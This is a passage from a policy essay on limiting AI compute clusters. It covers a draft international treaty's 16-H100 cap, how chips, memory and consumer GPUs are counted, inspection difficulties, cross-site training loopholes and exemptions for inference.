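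A cluster of 758 H100s running at 40% of peak BF16 throughput would need about four months to match the compute used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3 and almost 13 months to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. The limit therefore constrains companies that want to train leading models but still allows a lot of smaller-scale work.

### A draft treaty with a limit of 16 H100-equivalents

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, have proposed a far lower limit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would put every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility that inspectors monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would lead the treaty, which would also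 ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require official approval for those above 10²². The cluster rule is meant to enforce these training limits.

The number 16 follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running in FP8 at 50% of their peak, would reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days and 10²⁴ in two years, though they call these assumptions optimistic. In the training runs of O'Brien and colleagues, each H100 delivered 402 × 10¹² useful operations per second. At that rate, the same 16 chips would take 18 days to reach 10²² and almost five years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of an unmonitored cluster could therefore train a small model but would need years to break the ban.

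A cluster exceeds the limit if either its speed or its memory is greater than that of 16 H100s. The draft bases the speed test on TPP but doesn't specify which number format to use for a chip that supports several. The table shows the largest number of chips that would stay within each version of the limit.

| Chip | TPP in 16-bit format | TPP in the format with the highest rating | Memory of 1,280 GB |
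|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| H20 | 106 | 106 | 13 |
| B300 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| Rubin | 3 | 1 | – |

The H100's result in the second column is a rounding problem. The draft uses the chip's BF16 rating of 15,824, but US export rules use its FP8 rating of 15,832, so 16 H100s would exceed the limit by 0.05%. The memory test matters much more, because without it the owner could have 106 of Nvidia's H20s, which have little arithmetic speed but plenty of memory.

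### Finding and inspecting chips

Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them to declared facilities and submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

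How easily inspectors could find undeclared chips depends on cluster size. The table combines the assessment by Scher and colleagues with Epoch AI's estimate of 1,453 watts of IT power per H100.

| H100s | IT power | How hard the cluster is to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 145 MW | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Intelligence services can probably locate it |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Unclear |
| Fewer than 100 | Less than 0.15 MW | May be quite difficult |

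Sixteen H100s need about 23 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten electric kettles. The researchers expect this limit to be hard to enforce, and chose it partly because a lower one would be even less practical. Governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reports, interviews with technicians and whistleblowers.

Even a large site is easier to find than to measure. Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's site in Wuhu from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Satellite images would therefore be poor evidence that a site had exceeded a limit of, say, 75,000. An inspector with a list of serial numbers could determine whether it had, so the claim that chips are easy to verify holds mainly for governments that allow inspections.

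### Which chips count

Most public discussion of such limits is in terms of GPUs, a simpler unit than TPP. Suppose a law said that no company may have more than 10,000 GPUs. Taken literally, it wouldn't apply to Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips or Huawei's Ascend chips, so a company could legally have 10,000 GPUs and a million TPUs. The law would also have to specify whether it counts packages or the dies inside them, because 10,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell packages contain 20,000 dies.

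Careful drafting can solve this problem. The draft treaty's definition of AI chips covers GPUs, TPUs and other accelerators, and it may include hardware built for other purposes that works well for AI. The limit is in H100-equivalents, so it doesn't depend on whether Nvidia calls a package one GPU or two. But a wide definition can also cover machines that nobody bought for AI.

### Faster chips

A limit of 10,000 GPUs would also get weaker every time a company replaced its chips with faster ones. A company that replaced its H100s with Rubins could increase its FP8 capacity almost ninefold without adding any GPUs.

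Converting every chip to a fixed reference, such as the H100, largely solves this problem, though the result still depends on the number format. The conversion is also based on peak throughput, so a cap in H100-equivalents would restrict a run like Beam's more than one like Meta's, because Beam's used a much smaller share of its chips' peak.

Because the reference chip is fixed, the limit also corresponds to fewer chips as newer ones get faster. The highest TPP of Nvidia's leading GPU rose from 15,832 for the H100 to 140,000 for Rubin in about four years, or roughly 72% per year. If this continued, a single GPU would exceed the draft treaty's cluster limit of 16 H100-equivalents little more than a year after Rubin.

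Some rules set thresholds by electrical power instead of the number of chips. A Trump administration order in the Federal Register (2025) defines a "Data Center Project" as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. Power is easy to measure and doesn't require defining a GPU, but a fixed power threshold still corresponds to more computing over time, because newer chips usually deliver more computing per megawatt.

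Regular updates could keep a limit current as technology changes, but there are reasons both to raise it and to lower it. If the aim is to cover only the largest clusters, the limit has to rise. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to update its conditions regularly, and by late 2026 the order's original threshold would have covered many sites. Colossus 2 has 29 times the threshold speed in FP8.

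Better algorithms are a reason to lower the limit if the aim is to keep dangerous models out of reach. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, work that takes a cluster of 16 H100-equivalents today would take 5.3 after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three. Lowering the limit can't solve this alone, because the limit would eventually cover ordinary computers. The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods, which is by far its most intrusive provision.

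The head of the treaty's technical body could change the size limit immediately if delay would be a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto.

### Consumer cards

Gaming PCs contain GPUs too, so a literal limit of 10,000 GPUs could apply to a large electronics retailer, or to a university that counted the graphics chips in its office computers. Counting in H100-equivalents reduces the problem because weaker chips count for less. The RTX 4090, a powerful gaming card, has a third of an H100's TPP.

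The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is low enough to cover some consumer hardware, since 48 RTX 4090s exceed it. The treaty treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, even without a fast connection between them, and gives three eight-GPU H100 servers in one building as an example. Read literally, the definition would also cover a student dormitory with 48 gaming PCs that each have an RTX 4090. The limit was meant to be one that people would not break by accident, on the grounds that very few individuals own more than 16 H100s. That is true, but the people in a large building may together own the equivalent of more than 16.

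Executive Order 14110 avoided this by requiring both a single location and a fast network. The 2023 export rule instead applied lighter controls to chips not designed or marketed for data centres. That protects gamers but would let a buyer fill a warehouse with gaming cards. The order's test is better because it would exempt the dormitory and still cover a warehouse whose owner had connected the cards for training.

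### Splitting a cluster

A company could get around a limit of 10,000 GPUs by creating five subsidiaries with 10,000 each. It could also rent its chips, as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do, and then a limit on ownership wouldn't apply to it. The draft treaty solves the ownership problem by counting all the chips at a location, whoever owns them. The 2026 rule on remote access depends on who receives the computing power, so a Chinese company can't avoid it by having someone else own the chips.

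Clusters split among several sites are harder to regulate. The original test in Executive Order 14110 covered only machines in a single data centre, so a company could have built two clusters of 60,000 H100s in different cities without reaching the threshold in BF16. At the time, splitting a training run between sites was technically difficult, because ordinary data parallelism needs a fast network at every step.

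Researchers have reduced the amount of data sent between sites with methods that let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results. For example, suppose several sites, each with 16 H100s, train a model with 8 billion parameters, and each site processes a million tokens per step. At 400 × 10¹² useful operations per second per chip, a step takes 7.5 seconds. To combine the copies, each site sends about 32 gigabytes.

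| Connection | Time to combine the copies | Added time if sites combine every step | Added time if sites combine every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 gigabits per second | 10 seconds | 137% | 0.3% |
| 1 gigabit per second | 256 seconds | 3,413% | 6.8% |

The calculation assumes that the chips wait while the sites exchange data. It also leaves out the possibility that copies learn less from each token when they train separately for longer. Still, it shows that a limit on network speed can't prevent training across sites. About 20 such sites could together perform 10²⁴ operations in three months, if splitting the work didn't reduce their efficiency.

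To address this, the draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are "networked to perform workloads together", however slow the connection, and forbids countries from breaking up clusters to evade the limit. Scher and colleagues also intend the memory limit to make illicit training across sites harder. This limit probably helps because each site normally needs to hold a full copy of the model, so less memory means a smaller model.

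These provisions outlaw splitting but don't help anyone detect it, and a site that needs only 23 kilowatts is hard to find. The low limit does make large projects harder to hide. Hiding 100,000 H100s in groups of 16 would take 6,250 sites, each with its own staff, power and deliveries, while two sites would be enough under a limit of 100,000.

The 2026 export rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Running one training job across several sites could well bring them under this definition. The threshold seems easier to avoid with separate jobs. A Chinese company could rent the equivalent of 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres and run a different experiment in each. It would have the equivalent of 7,000 H100s in total without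 any single site or linked group exceeding the threshold.

### Inference and other uses

A limit on hardware also applies to companies that don't train large models. A company with 20,000 GPUs might use them to answer customers' questions, forecast the weather or recommend videos. The threshold in Executive Order 14110 was based on a cluster's capacity for training, so it covered clusters whose owners never trained anything. This mattered little because the order only required a report. A ban at the same threshold would have stopped useful work that has little to do with the risks of training.

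One solution is to exempt certain uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security excludes commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies, from its rule on remote access because it considers them less of a threat. But a data centre can quickly switch the same chips to training a language model, so the rule also requires a licence when a data centre's use changes after the export. Enforcing this requirement depends on someone detecting the change.

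The draft treaty would instead allow large clusters and monitor what they do. Inspectors would first determine whether chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Running existing models would remain legal. Training has become harder to distinguish from running a model because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, as a chatbot does. Inspectors would initially need continuing physical access to the chips. Mechanisms built into the chips could later replace some inspections, but the researchers expect it to take another two to five years to develop versions that can withstand a hostile government.

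In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre also relies on such mechanisms. At first, those in charge of the hardware would report its computation to a national and an international agency. Later, the hardware would report directly to the international agency, which could lower the permitted amount as algorithms improved. A company could own any number of chips as long as their computation stayed within the limit. This would remove the main objection to counting idle or harmless hardware, but the limit would once again apply to operations, and regulators would depend on the chips to count them correctly.
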